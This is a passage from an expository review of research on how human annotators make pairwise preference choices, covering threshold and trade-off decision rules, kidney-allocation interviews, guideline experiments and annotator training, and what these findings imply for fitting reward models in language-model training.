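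In 1972 Tversky proposed a different procedure, elimination by aspects. The chooser picks one desirable aspect, with a probability that reflects its importance, drops every option that lacks it, and repeats this until one option is left. With two options, only an aspect that one has and the other lacks can decide the choice. If answer A's only advantage is its sound citations, with a weight of 3, and answer B's is its friendly tone, with a weight of 1, A wins 75% of the time. The elimination rule is deterministic, and all the randomness comes from which aspect the chooser picks. If no two options share any aspects, the choice probabilities are exactly those of a Bradley-Terry model, so a dataset made this way would fit the noisy-choice model perfectly even though the annotators never weighed one answer's advantages against the other's.

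The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues argue that such shortcuts, which ignore some of the information, can be faster than complex methods and sometimes more accurate. They studied tallying and, most famously, take-the-best, a lexicographic rule for questions with a right answer, such as which of two cities has more people. Take-the-best ranks the clues by how well each predicts the answer. An annotator who ignores some of the information on the screen may therefore still be doing a good job.

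### Cycles from orderly preferences

A person's majority choices can form a cycle even if the person never holds cyclic preferences. In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober illustrate this with a student who offers an adviser a choice of two meeting places, three times a week. The adviser picks the alumni center over the library two times out of three, the library over the coffee shop two times out of three, and the coffee shop over the alumni center two times out of three. The adviser teaches in a different building each day and always picks the nearer place, so each day's ranking is consistent and the cycle appears only when the choices are added up across days.

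If people switch between orderly rankings like this, their choices must satisfy a condition called the triangle inequality:

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

Whenever someone ranks A above B and B above C, they also rank A above C. If each of the first two preferences holds 90% of the time, both hold together at least 80% of the time, so the person must choose A over C at least 80% of the time. Someone who chooses A over C only 70% of the time violates this bound, even though their majority choices contain no cycle.

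Regenwetter and colleagues tested Tversky's gamble data against this inequality. The inequality allows some cycles in majority choices, like the adviser's, but overall it is stricter than a ban on such cycles. Six of the eight students broke it somewhere, but only one did so by more than chance could explain. The researchers then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, three sets of gambles and 20 repetitions of each pair. Only one student broke the inequality significantly, in two of the three sets.

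They make a similar point about the priority heuristic, a rule that Gigerenzer and two colleagues proposed in 2006 for choices between gambles. The main evidence for it was that it predicted the majority's choice more often than rival theories did. But a majority can match the rule on every pair of gambles even if no individual follows it, for the same reason that the adviser's choices are orderly on each of the three days but form a cycle when combined.

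This reply defends the idea that preferences are orderly, but not the Bradley-Terry model. As with the threshold rule's cycle, a Bradley-Terry fit predicts even odds for each pair, while the adviser's choices split two to one. The adviser is also following a very simple rule, which is to go to the nearest place. An annotator who puts accuracy first on one day and tone first on the next would pass Regenwetter and colleagues' test and still cause the same trouble as a mixed crowd.

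### Thresholds or trade-offs

Cycles don't prove that someone is ignoring information, either. Tversky described another procedure that can produce them, in which a person compares two options on every feature, decides how much each difference matters, and adds up the advantages on each side. He proved that with three or more features, this procedure avoids cycles only if each difference counts in exact proportion to its size. For example, if a difference of four points counts for more than twice as much as a difference of two, some options will form a cycle.

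Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, compared the threshold rule with this kind of trade-off. They reanalysed Tversky's gamble experiment and four replications, with 116 participants in all, including 26 whom the original researchers had screened out early. For 41 people, their Bayesian analysis favoured a model that produces cycles. The trade-off model fitted 31 of them better, the threshold model fitted 4 better, and both models fitted the other 6. Even in Regenwetter and colleagues' own data, a cycle-producing model best fitted the choices of 4 of the 18 students.

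These tendencies were fairly stable. Of the 29 people who had shown signs of the pattern in other choices, 20 showed it here, compared with 5 of the 31 people who had shown no such signs.

One of Tversky's students is an interesting case because we know what he said he was doing. After the experiment he explained that he took the higher payoff when the gambles differed a little and the higher probability when they differed a lot. This is a threshold rule, and Tversky thought it described his choices well. But the choices changed gradually. He took the larger payoff in about 68% of choices between neighbouring gambles, 40% when they were two steps apart, 15% at three steps and 5% at four. A fixed threshold would produce one rate for small differences and another for large ones, with a sudden drop in between. Ranyard and colleagues found that the threshold model fitted this student poorly and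 the trade-off model fitted him well. (A threshold that moved from one trial to the next would also produce a gradual decline, so perhaps he was right after all.)

Birnbaum (2010) reached a similar conclusion from three other tests with gambles. Few people made choices that fit any threshold rule like Tversky's, including the priority heuristic.

So strict threshold rules seem to be rare for simple gambles, but it's less clear that they're rare in annotation. The two features of a simple gamble, the amount of money and the chance of winning it, are easy to trade off because they serve the same end. It's less obvious how much warmth in a chatbot's answer would make up for a loss of accuracy.

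### Twenty interviews about a kidney

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, studied choices with harder trade-offs. They interviewed 20 members of the US public online and asked them to imagine sitting on a hospital committee that sets rules for allocating kidneys. Participants first said which facts about a patient should count. They then made three choices, each between two patients, and explained each one.

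Each profile listed six features: years of life gained, number of dependents, obesity, weekly working hours after the transplant, years on the waiting list and past serious crimes. In the first comparison, the interviewers set two features that the participant had called relevant against each other. The second and third comparisons were the same for everyone. The researchers chose them because people in an earlier study had often changed their answers to them. Participants disagreed on both, with 14 of the 20 choosing patient A in the second comparison and 12 in the third.

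Many people's explanations sounded like rules:

| What people described | Participants | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping small differences | 7 | Ignoring a gap of two years on the waiting list |
| Treating dependents as none or any | 3 | Counting one child and two children the same |
| Using the most important feature that clearly differs | 4 | Life years first, dependents only if life years are close |
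| Settling a hard case on one feature | 8 | Waiting time, once everything else seemed to cancel out |
| Giving each patient points | 4 | Three points against two, with some features counting more |

The counts overlap because people combined procedures. The participant who put life years first also assigned points in difficult cases. Half of the 20 participants used a cut-off or some other way of counting a feature that was not proportional to its size. Some also gave a feature a smaller role than the others, for example by using dependents only to break ties because it seemed unfair to penalise people without children.

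Other rules depended on context. Two participants counted dependents only if the dependents, or the patient, were young. Another gave waiting time more weight when the patients were similar in other ways. One valued waiting time but would put a newcomer with a year to live ahead of someone who had waited longer.

A cut-off could also come from the interviewers. They told participants, as background rather than as an instruction, that people on dialysis live for five to ten years on average, and four participants then counted waiting time only when it fell within that range. Labelling guidelines often contain similar background remarks, so some rules that seem to be an annotator's own may come from the guidelines.

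Not everyone had a settled procedure. Four people changed their minds during the interview about whether a feature mattered. One had ruled out working hours, then got stuck on the second comparison and used them as a sign of quality of life. Six said they were unsure of their judgments, and some of them said more information about the patients might change their choice. Two gave reasons that were unclear or that shifted between comparisons. If a person fills in missing facts differently each time, a reward model will treat the variation in their choices as noise, even if they apply the same rule throughout.

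After the comparisons, the interviewers showed participants five descriptions of how a person might decide, including going with one's gut and avoiding regret. Most said the closest match to their own method was giving each feature a weight and adding or comparing the weights. A set of if-then rules came second. But when asked for the weights, people could say only that one feature mattered more than another. Many participants thought they were weighing features, but their accounts of particular choices often described dropping features or putting them in order. Keswani and colleagues learned more from those accounts than from the five descriptions, partly because people often confused their own method with the policy they would recommend.

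### A model built from the interviews

Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, turned these descriptions into a model that can learn a person's rules from their choices. An editing rule first converts each feature of each patient into points. It may give a feature no points, give the same points for any number of dependents, or add fewer points for each extra year of life than for the year before. An aggregation rule then combines the points and picks a patient.

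They derive this structure from five axioms, which in plain words are:

1. Swapping the two options on the screen does not affect the choice.
2. The rates at which A beats B and B beats C determine the rate at which A beats C.
3. For any option and any probability between 0 and 1, there is some other option that it beats with that probability.
4. The effects of changing two features separately determine the effect of changing both together.
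5. The same holds if certain context features, such as the patient's age, may alter how the other features count.

The first three axioms imply that every option has a single score and that the chance of choosing A over B depends on A's score minus B's. The fourth makes the score a sum of separate points for each feature. Adding Luce's axiom about relative odds gives a Bradley-Terry model. The fifth axiom is a looser alternative to the fourth.

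Ignoring small differences was one of the most common things people described in the interviews, but the model's editing stage can't represent it. That stage processes one patient at a time, so it can represent "none or any dependents" but not "ignore a difference of less than three years", which requires comparing both patients. The second axiom also excludes certainty, because if A and B each beat C every time, those rates provide no information about how often A beats B.

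Cousins and colleagues tested the model on data from an earlier kidney study, in which people judged 60 pairs of patients a day for ten days. One group of 15 participants saw four features per patient, and another of 40 saw five. After removing repeated pairs and sessions with failed attention checks, the researchers had roughly 330 to 380 choices per person. They also simulated five decision-makers who used rules from the interviews, with 1,000 choices each. One followed a lexicographic rule, preferring a patient with any dependents, then comparing life years, then waiting time, and choosing at random if none of these settled it. Another counted the features that favored each patient and chose the patient with more.

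For each person, real or simulated, the researchers fitted the models to 70% of the choices and predicted the rest. Average accuracy was:

| Model | 15 participants | 40 participants | Simulated rule-followers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, neural-network score | 90% | 78% | 77% |
| Logistic regression | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |
| Neural-network classifier | 89% | 86% | 87% |
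| Two-stage rule model | 90% | 90% | 89% |

Logistic regression on the differences between patients is also a Bradley-Terry model, with a weighted sum as its score, and so is this version of the rule model. All three models use the same formula to turn scores into choices, but they differ in how they build the scores and how the researchers fitted them. The 77% therefore doesn't show that Bradley-Terry cannot handle rule-followers, and the 12-point gap between the first row and the last is weak evidence about the formula.

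The rule model did better than logistic regression and the neural-network classifier on every simulated decision-maker except the one that tallied. Tallying also needs both patients at once, because it compares them on each feature to see which is ahead. It can produce cycles. For example, if three options score (1, 2, 3), (2, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 2) on three features, the second beats the first, the third beats the second, and the first beats the third, each on two of the three features. No model that gives each option a single score can reproduce that cycle.

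### Why good predictions settle so little

For the real participants, logistic regression did almost as well as the rule model. Very different procedures usually pick the same winner, so this result doesn't show that people weigh features or that the difference between procedures is unimportant. If options have four yes-or-no features, each set by a coin toss, a lexicographic rule and tallying give the same winner in 90% of the random pairs where both produce one. A model of the wrong procedure can therefore reach about the same accuracy as the best models in the table.

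Two models can predict a person's choices about equally well but describe them differently, as happened with one participant in the kidney data. The rule model predicted this person's choices 78% of the time and logistic regression 76%, a difference well within the spread between repeated tests. In the rule model, going from no dependents to one mattered far more than going from one to two, and extra decades of life counted only for patients without dependents. Logistic regression captured neither pattern because it gives every feature a fixed weight.

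The difference matters when a model is applied to cases unlike those it was trained on. In that study, nobody had more than two dependents. The weighted sum would give a patient with six dependents three times as much credit for them as a patient with two, while a person who considers only whether a patient has any dependents would give both the same. Testing the model on the original data would not expose this mistake, because the data includes no such patients.

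Training a language model on the fitted score makes such cases common. Suppose an annotator wants answers to cite at least one source and doesn't care how many, and the training answers contain between zero and two citations. A linear reward model might learn to give one point per citation and two points for being correct. It then gives 4 points to a correct answer with two citations and 5 points to an incorrect answer with five. The annotator would pick the correct answer, but training pushes the language model towards the incorrect one, and it will keep adding citations as long as they earn points. Cousins and colleagues did not train anything on their fitted models, so nobody knows how large this effect would be for kidney choices. To find out which rule someone uses, researchers can do as Tversky did and construct pairs on which the candidate rules disagree. Here, they could compare an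 answer with one citation to an answer with five.

### From kidney patients to chatbot answers

When an interviewer asks people to explain a difficult choice they have just made, they may come up with a tidy rule that had no part in the decision. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot detect considerations that people used but did not mention. Talking also changed some participants' views, and an annotator who works through hundreds of pairs alone has no such conversation. Each person made only three comparisons, two of them chosen for their difficulty, so the interviews cannot show how often anyone uses a rule on ordinary pairs.

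Choice experiments avoid invented reasons, but they only show which procedures fit someone's choices. If two procedures lead to the same choices, no number of choices can show which one the person used.

The format of the options may matter most. A kidney profile is a short list of labelled facts, with the two patients side by side. Tversky argued that people compare options feature by feature when a display presents them that way, and are more likely to judge each option as a whole when they see one at a time. Annotators usually see two answers together, which may encourage comparison, but the features of an answer aren't labelled. Annotators have to decide which features to look for and then find them in the text. Two people who both apply the rule "any factual error loses" will choose differently if only one of them spots the error, and someone who spots no errors may fall back on length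 or tone. Kidney profiles avoid this problem because everyone can read facts such as the number of dependents directly from the list.

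## Experiments that change what annotators are told

Interviews and choice records show how people decide under one set of instructions. To measure how much instructions affect labels, researchers randomly assign annotators to different instructions and give them similar or identical items. In most of these experiments, annotators judge a single item, such as a social-media post, so the results are only indirect evidence about how people compare chatbot answers.

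### Detailed guidelines and short definitions

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish two aims for a labelling project. Descriptive annotation asks annotators for their own view, while prescriptive annotation asks them to apply one specified standard. A researcher studying what people find hateful needs descriptive labels, but a social-media company that wants a model to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive ones.

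To show the difference, they randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20. All three groups marked the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not hateful, but with different instructions:

| Question | Further guidance | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
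| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. It equals (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Chance agreement is high here because annotators used one of the two labels far more often than the other. If the people who gave their own view had assigned labels at random in the same proportions, they would still have agreed about 67% of the time. They actually agreed 74% of the time, which gives a kappa of only about 0.2.

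The short-definition group is needed because the other two groups differ in both the question and the length of the guidance. It received the same question as the detailed-guidelines group, but its members agreed with each other no more than those of the own-view group did. So the detailed guidelines raised agreement, and the impersonal wording of the question did not. The short-definition group also disagreed on much the same posts as the own-view group, which suggests that people with little guidance fall back on their own opinions.

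An instruction such as "choose the more helpful answer" probably works like the short definition, since annotators read "helpful" in different ways.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports a similar jump. Three people classified a set of texts, then classified them again with a revised codebook that had clearer definitions, explicit rules about what to include and exclude, and advice on mixed cases. Their agreement score rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. No control group repeated the task with the old codebook, so practice may account for some of the gain. Thirteen language models also did the task, and most of the recent ones moved closer to the human labels with the revised codebook. Two small models did worse with the longer instructions.

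### Agreement on a wrong rule

If the guidelines had told annotators to mark every post that contains a swear word as hateful, they would have agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa close to 1. But they would have labeled friendly banter with swearing as hateful and polite calls to expel a minority as not hateful. A bad rule that is easy to apply can therefore produce higher agreement than a good rule that requires judgment.

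The kappa of 0.78 shows that guidelines can get annotators to apply a specified belief in place of their own. It does not show that the guideline labels are better than the labels with a kappa of 0.20, because Röttger and colleagues had no independent measure of which posts were hateful and doubt that a single truth about this exists. They see an advantage in using guidelines this way, since outsiders can read the guidelines and object to them, but also a risk, since whoever writes the guidelines may disregard the views of minorities.

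If annotators are supposed to apply a standard, disagreement is a sign that someone misapplied it or that it has a gap, and the developer can try to fix either problem. If they are supposed to give their own view, disagreement may reflect a real difference in belief, which is what the developer set out to measure. Nobody can tell whether a disagreement reflects a mistake or a difference of opinion unless the dataset's aim is stated.

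More detailed guidelines would also change the distances between a reward model's scores. Suppose annotators compared pairs of answers and agreed at the rates Röttger and colleagues found, and each annotator sided with the majority equally often on every pair. At 73.9% agreement, each annotator picks the majority's choice about 85% of the time, which gives a Bradley-Terry gap of 1.7. At 93.7% agreement, each picks it about 97% of the time, and the gap is 3.4. The gap doubles even though the answers and the annotators' opinions of their quality are the same.

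### Examples that annotators copy

Annotators can also pick up unintended rules from the examples in their instructions. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) looked at 14 datasets that test language understanding, for which crowdworkers had written questions after reading instructions with a few examples. On average, about 73% of the instruction examples for a dataset shared one simple word pattern, as did about 61% of the questions the crowdworkers wrote. In the instructions for QUOREF, a dataset about working out whom or what a phrase refers to, about 36% of the examples began with "What is the name", and about 59% of the collected questions followed the same pattern.

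This overlap could come from the task, since "how long" is a natural way to ask about a duration. To check, Parmar and colleagues asked ten graduate students to write questions for two of the tasks, with and without examples in the instructions. For questions about the duration of events, 68% used "how long" when the instructions included examples and 38% when they didn't. For QUOREF, 32% used "What is the name" with examples and 8% without. So the examples had a large effect, although many questions used "how long" even without them. The experiment was small, and its participants were students of language technology rather than crowdworkers.

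The copied patterns also affected models trained on the data. Parmar and colleagues trained a model only on questions that followed the dominant pattern in DROP, a dataset of numerical questions, many about American football. The model scored 75.7 on new questions with the pattern and 31.8 on questions without it. The gaps were smaller in the other datasets they tested, and larger models were generally less affected.

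These people wrote questions, so the results don't show that annotators copy examples when they compare finished answers, though they could easily do so. If the guidelines illustrate "helpful" with three pairs of answers and the one with bullet points wins each time, an annotator may conclude that the developer wants bullet points. That rule would come partly from the guidelines and partly from the annotator. Something similar happened in the kidney interviews, where four participants turned a background remark about life on dialysis into a cut-off for waiting time.

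### Asking for facts or for a verdict

A developer who has settled on a rule can ask annotators whether an item breaks it, or ask whether the item has the features the rule prohibits and have a computer work out the verdict from their answers. Both methods should give the same result if the rule depends only on those features.

For *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) invented four codes of conduct: a dress code for an office or school, a policy on school meals, a code for dogs in apartment buildings and guidelines for comments in an online forum. Each code prohibited three features, such as a high sugar content in a meal or obscene language in a comment. Crowdworkers saw photographs of clothes, meals and dogs, or short pieces of text.

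One group answered yes or no to each of the three features and never saw the rule. If someone said that any of the three was present, the researchers counted this as a judgment that the item broke the rule. The other group read the rule, said whether the item broke it and then picked the features that justified their answer. For each code, there were 2,000 items with 20 people per item in each group. (Balagopalan and colleagues call the feature questions "descriptive", but they don't mean descriptive annotation in Röttger and colleagues' sense.)

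The share of people who found a violation differed between the groups by an average of about 10 percentage points for clothing and comments and about 20 points for meals and dogs, ignoring the direction of the difference. The difference mostly went one way, with people who answered questions about features producing more violations, by up to 8 points for clothing and comments and by 15 to 20 points for meals and dogs. They were also more likely to say that a feature was present for 11 of the 12 features.

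Clear cases lower these averages. Nearly everyone agrees, for example, that a suit satisfies a dress code. The two groups' verdicts differed significantly on 37.8% of all meals and on about 63% of contentious meals, those on which at least 20% of the people who answered feature questions dissented. They differed significantly on only 3.5% of all comments.

Balagopalan and colleagues tested several explanations:

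- **Missing context.** Perhaps people judge "high skin exposure" differently once they know that the setting is an office. A third group answered the feature questions with a sentence about the setting, and its answers still differed significantly from the verdicts for all four codes.
- **Negative wording.** Asking whether an item complied with the rule, instead of whether it broke it, made no significant difference.
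- **Order.** People who knew the rule gave similar verdicts whether they judged the features before or after the verdict.

The result for order suggests that thinking about the features first is not enough to produce the harsher labels. People seem to judge a borderline feature differently when they know that a verdict depends on it.

Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the item the benefit of the doubt because a wrong verdict could harm someone, while a wrong description is only a factual mistake. According to decision theory, someone who thinks that wrongly calling a dog "large" is as bad as wrongly calling it "not large" should call it "large" if they are more than 50% sure that it is. Someone who thinks a false accusation is three times as bad as a missed violation should find a violation only if they are more than 75% sure. Two people who are equally sure that a dog is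 large can therefore give different labels. The experiments are consistent with this explanation but don't test it directly.

Balagopalan and colleagues argue that all the groups in Röttger and colleagues' hate-speech experiment, even the one with detailed guidelines, made factual judgments, because deciding that a post "meets the criteria" is not the same as finding that its author broke a policy. If they are right, a company that trains its moderation model on labels like these will get a stricter model than its annotators would endorse. However, the difference was fairly small for forum comments, which are the closest match to that case.

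Balagopalan and colleagues trained classifiers on either feature labels or verdicts, then tested them on verdicts about new items. The models trained on feature labels were less accurate and more likely to report violations where people had found none. Using feature labels reduced accuracy about as much as corrupting 20–40% of the training labels or discarding 50–95% of the data. For forum comments, switching a small model from feature labels to verdicts improved its accuracy by 5.5%, while replacing it with a larger model and keeping the feature labels improved accuracy by 2.1%. Results for comments varied a lot between training runs, so the exact figures matter less than the general size of the effect.

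### Labels assembled from checklists

A developer who builds preference labels from a checklist makes the same substitution. The annotator answers questions such as "Does the answer contain a factual error?" and a formula then decides which answer wins. In the Great Fire example, an annotator would have to tick "factual error" for answer A, which dates the outbreak a day late. If the formula disqualifies any answer with a factual error, A always loses, even though the same annotator might excuse the one-day error if asked whether A breaks a rule against factual errors and should lose for it.

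The formula can also magnify small errors. Suppose an answer has none of three prohibited features, but annotators wrongly tick each one 10% of the time. If these mistakes are independent, a formula that rejects an answer for any tick will reject this one 27% of the time. A formula that tolerates one tick would reject it less than 3% of the time.

Excess ticks distort comparisons less than single-item labels when both answers contain equally many borderline claims, because the ticks fall on both and partly cancel out. They won't cancel if one answer is much longer, because it contains more claims that someone might tick. A checklist veto would then penalise thorough answers, and training on such labels could teach a chatbot to say less. This is an inference from Balagopalan and colleagues' work, which did not test comparisons.

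Whether the harsher labels are wrong depends on what the developer wants. Balagopalan and colleagues treat the verdict as the correct label because they want models to reproduce the judgments people would make. They leave open whether people ought to establish the facts first and then apply the rule mechanically. A developer who wants a ban on invented citations enforced exactly as written may prefer the ticks. One who wants to know which answer people think is better should at least collect some direct verdicts and check how often the formula gives a different label.

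Checklists might still be worth using if they make labels more consistent, but whether they do seems to depend on the feature being rated. *CQA-Eval* (2025) compared medical experts' ratings of long answers to clinical questions with ratings by the language model GPT-4o. Fine-grained instructions brought the model closer to the experts on correctness, but coarse instructions worked better for relevance. This may be because a reader can check correctness one claim at a time, while relevance depends on the whole answer. The result is only indirect evidence about human annotators, because the comparison measures the model's agreement with people, not people's agreement with one another.

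### People who know that they are training an AI

People may also change their choices when they learn what the choices are for. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) tested this with the ultimatum game in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*. One player proposes how to split $10, and the other player, the responder, accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, neither player gets anything. A responder who cares only about money should accept any offer above zero, but many people reject offers they consider unfair.

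In the first experiment, 213 people responded to 24 offers of $1 to $6, half from an AI and half from another person. Their bonus was a small percentage of what they earned in one round. The researchers told 110 of them that their choices would train an AI they would meet in a later session, and told the other 103 nothing about training. The people who thought they were training an AI rejected more offers of $1 to $3, although this reduced their expected earnings. The two groups treated offers of $4 to $6 alike.

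Participants might have rejected unfair offers to get better offers for themselves later. So a second experiment added a group of 107 people who believed that only others would face the AI they trained. This group also accepted fewer unfair offers than the control group, and its acceptance rate did not differ significantly from that of the 127 people who expected to face the AI themselves.

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, report five experiments with the same overall result, each with roughly 200 to 300 participants according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. People who had trained an AI kept up the new behaviour in a later session, even after the researchers told them their choices would no longer train anything. In three further experiments, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), in *Do People Think Fast or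 Slow When Training AI?*, designed the game so that trainers would earn more, both at the time and later, by accepting unfair offers. People rejected unfair offers anyway, which the researchers interpret as a sign of intuition rather than calculation.

The effect seems to come from training an AI and not just from dealing with one, since participants in the 2023 experiments treated offers from AI and human partners alike. *Lay belief about AI and its decision-making* (2026) did find a difference, but in the other direction, with people choosing more by payoff when they thought their opponent was an AI. In the 2023 experiments, however, the training groups' screens showed a picture of a webcam as a reminder, so these participants may have behaved better partly because they felt watched.

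These experiments show that people training an AI can make different choices from similar people choosing for themselves. The noisy-choice model doesn't represent this difference. Participants in the kidney interviews had a related difficulty, confusing their own way of deciding with the policy they would recommend. The experiments don't show that people switched to a rule, because the results are group averages, which could look the same whether participants had decided to reject everything below $4 or had come to care a little more about fairness.

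Annotators know that their work trains AI systems, so it's probably impossible to remove this influence on them. It may not always be harmful. A developer who wants to know how an AI should behave might prefer the trainers' answers to the control group's. But two annotators who both try to teach the system good behaviour may have different ideas of what that is, and neither is reporting which answer they would rather receive.

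### Teaching people the quantity that the algorithm assumes

If instructions can change how people choose, a developer could teach annotators the rule that the learning algorithm already assumes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using a simple driving game. People compared short clips of a van moving around a grid. The van loses 1 point for each move on ordinary road and 2 for each move on brick, and gains 50 for reaching the goal.

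The usual model assumes that people compare clips by partial return, the total points earned within each clip. An alternative assumes that they compare clips by regret, the points the van's moves lose relative to the best possible route. Suppose the only way to the goal begins with three brick cells. One clip shows the van crossing them, for −6 points. Another shows it driving three cells in the wrong direction on ordinary road, for −3. Someone who compares partial return picks the wrong-way clip because its total is higher. But that clip has a regret of 6, because the van has lost 3 points and will lose another 3 getting back. Crossing the brick has a regret of zero, so someone who compares regret picks that clip instead.

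Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues first taught everyone the game's scoring, so they knew the true reward and could check what an algorithm learned from the choices. Then they tried to influence how people chose, in three ways:

1. They displayed each clip's partial return or regret next to it, without telling people to use the number.
2. They trained people to compute one of the two quantities and to choose by it, using worked examples and practice pairs with feedback.
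3. They changed only the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", while others saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" (for partial return) or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" (for regret).

They also repeated the training experiment with a twist, in which people learned the rule in the driving game and then applied it in a space game with different scoring. The table gives the share of choices that matched each rule exactly, with no allowance for noise:

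| Change | Target rule | People (changed group / control) | Match in control group | Match in changed group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the quantity | Partial return | 39 / 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Showing the quantity | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% |
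| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| New question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| New question | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Within the original game, showing annotators the quantity worked for both rules, and so did training them. The usual noisy version of each rule, which uses a logistic curve, also fitted their choices significantly better than the control group's. Showing the quantity is only a proof of concept, because a developer who could compute it would already know the reward and would not need annotators. Training is more practical. Rewording the question had a smaller effect, which was significant only for partial return.

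Rewording a question can have unpredictable effects. A further experiment used a version of the game with random teleportation and asked people, "Which path do you prefer to start with?" The question was meant to direct them towards a third quantity, the change in the score they could expect. It had no significant effect on how well their choices matched that quantity, but it moved those choices significantly closer to the regret model.

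People can follow a rule without believing in it. When asked how often they agreed that the higher-scoring clip was better, on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), people trained on partial return averaged 4.2 and people trained on regret averaged 6.3. Untrained people's choices also matched regret more often than partial return. So the partial-return training moved people away from how they naturally choose, and their labels show how well they learned the rule rather than what they thought of the clips.

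The training experiment also changed the question annotators answered. People trained on partial return saw "which path has the highest score so far?", which has a factual answer and is hardly a question about preference. The improvement therefore reflects both the training and the new question.

### When a taught rule fails to transfer

In the space game, people trained on partial return still followed that rule, but the labels of people trained on regret matched the regret rule no better than the control group's did. This matters because a developer would need to train annotators on simple cases with known answers and then rely on them in new ones.

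Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues think fatigue is the main reason. Computing regret requires working out the best route from wherever the van ends up, and the participants had to learn a second game afterwards. On seven-point scales, the regret group found it harder to stay focused than the partial-return group (2.4 against 1.2, where 7 is very difficult) and rated their ability to compute the quantity lower (4.6 against 6.0). The regret group agreed with their rule more (6.6 against 4.8), so reluctance doesn't explain the failure. Another possible reason is that the control group already matched regret 73% of the time, which left less room for improvement.

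This suggests that a rule has to be easy to apply as well as sensible. Annotators can probably carry "prefer the answer without invented citations" from one topic to another more easily than "prefer the answer that leaves the user best placed to finish the task", even if they think the second rule is better.

### Better fit, mixed rewards

Making annotators' choices fit the model is meant to improve the reward learned from them. To test whether it did, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues divided each set of choices into batches, learned a reward from each batch and checked how often the best strategy under that reward was almost perfect in the real game.

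Showing people the quantity generally improved the learned rewards for both rules. Training on regret also helped, as did both kinds of training in the space game, even though the regret group's choices there fitted the regret model no better than before. But in the driving game, the partial-return algorithm learned worse rewards from the labels of people trained on partial return than from the control group's labels, even though the trained group's choices fitted the algorithm's assumption much better.

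The explanation is that comparing the partial returns of equally long clips cannot show whether a constant has been added to the reward for every move. If both clips last three moves, adding 2 points per move adds 6 to both totals, so the comparison stays the same. But the addition can change the best way to drive. A van that loses 1 point per move should hurry to the goal, but if the added points turn that loss into a gain of 1, the van can do best by driving around forever. Labels can distinguish these rewards only when one clip in a pair ends early, and the random driving in this experiment produced too few useful pairs of this kind. When the researchers added 50 artificial pairs in which one clip reached the goal early, the partial-return algorithm learned better rewards from every group's labels.

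The partial-return algorithm did well on labels from people trained on regret, even though it assumes a different rule. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest this is because regret already accounts for how close each move brings the van to the goal. An algorithm that treats regret as points then learns how good each move is compared with the best available one, which is enough to play well.

So a rule that matches the model's assumption is good to teach only if it also makes people's choices depend on what the developer needs to learn, and if the pairs they compare reveal it.

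### How far the result reaches

The evidence for training comes from only ten people per group. Each person made about 50 choices, and the significance tests treat these as hundreds of separate observations, which makes the results look more certain than they are. The researchers also excluded 19 of 49 participants in the first training experiment and 33 of 60 in the experiment with different questions, for misunderstanding the game or not paying attention. In the first training experiment, they excluded 9 of 19 people from the control group, 9 of 19 from the partial-return group and only 1 of 11 from the regret group. Perhaps learning about regret also taught people the game. Whatever the reason, the remaining groups may have differed in more than their training.

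Chatbot conversations are also a harder case because a chatbot answer has no running score, so a trainer cannot check an annotator's practice choices against a known total. Most language model training compares single responses, for which partial return and regret are usually equivalent. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect their approach to be more useful for tasks with many steps, where an annotator might have to decide whether to reward an agent for what it has achieved so far or for making good decisions.

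Teaching annotators which quantity to compare also doesn't make them err more often when the options are close. An annotator who computes both totals correctly will pick a clip with 10 points over one with 9 as reliably as over one with 2. Like labels from a strict veto, these labels won't show how much better one option is. A developer who wants that information would have to ask for it separately, for instance by having annotators report the difference in points.

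## What labelling instructions and quality checks ask of annotators

Commercial annotators learn their rules from written guidelines, answers to their questions, and the quality checks that determine whether they keep their jobs. AI companies publish little of this material. Most public information comes from two unusually open papers from 2022, some leaks, and interviews with workers, most of whom want to stay anonymous.

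### OpenAI's order of priorities

InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, is the best-documented case. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to label its data, according to *Structured Like a Language Model* (2022). Its researchers wrote the instructions and answered questions about edge cases in a shared chat room. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, quotes their description of the aim: "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study".

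In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) looked for annotators who shared their preferences. They had candidates flag sensitive text and rank model outputs, then compared the answers with their own. The cutoff was about 75% agreement on each task, but they applied it loosely and made the final choice subjectively.

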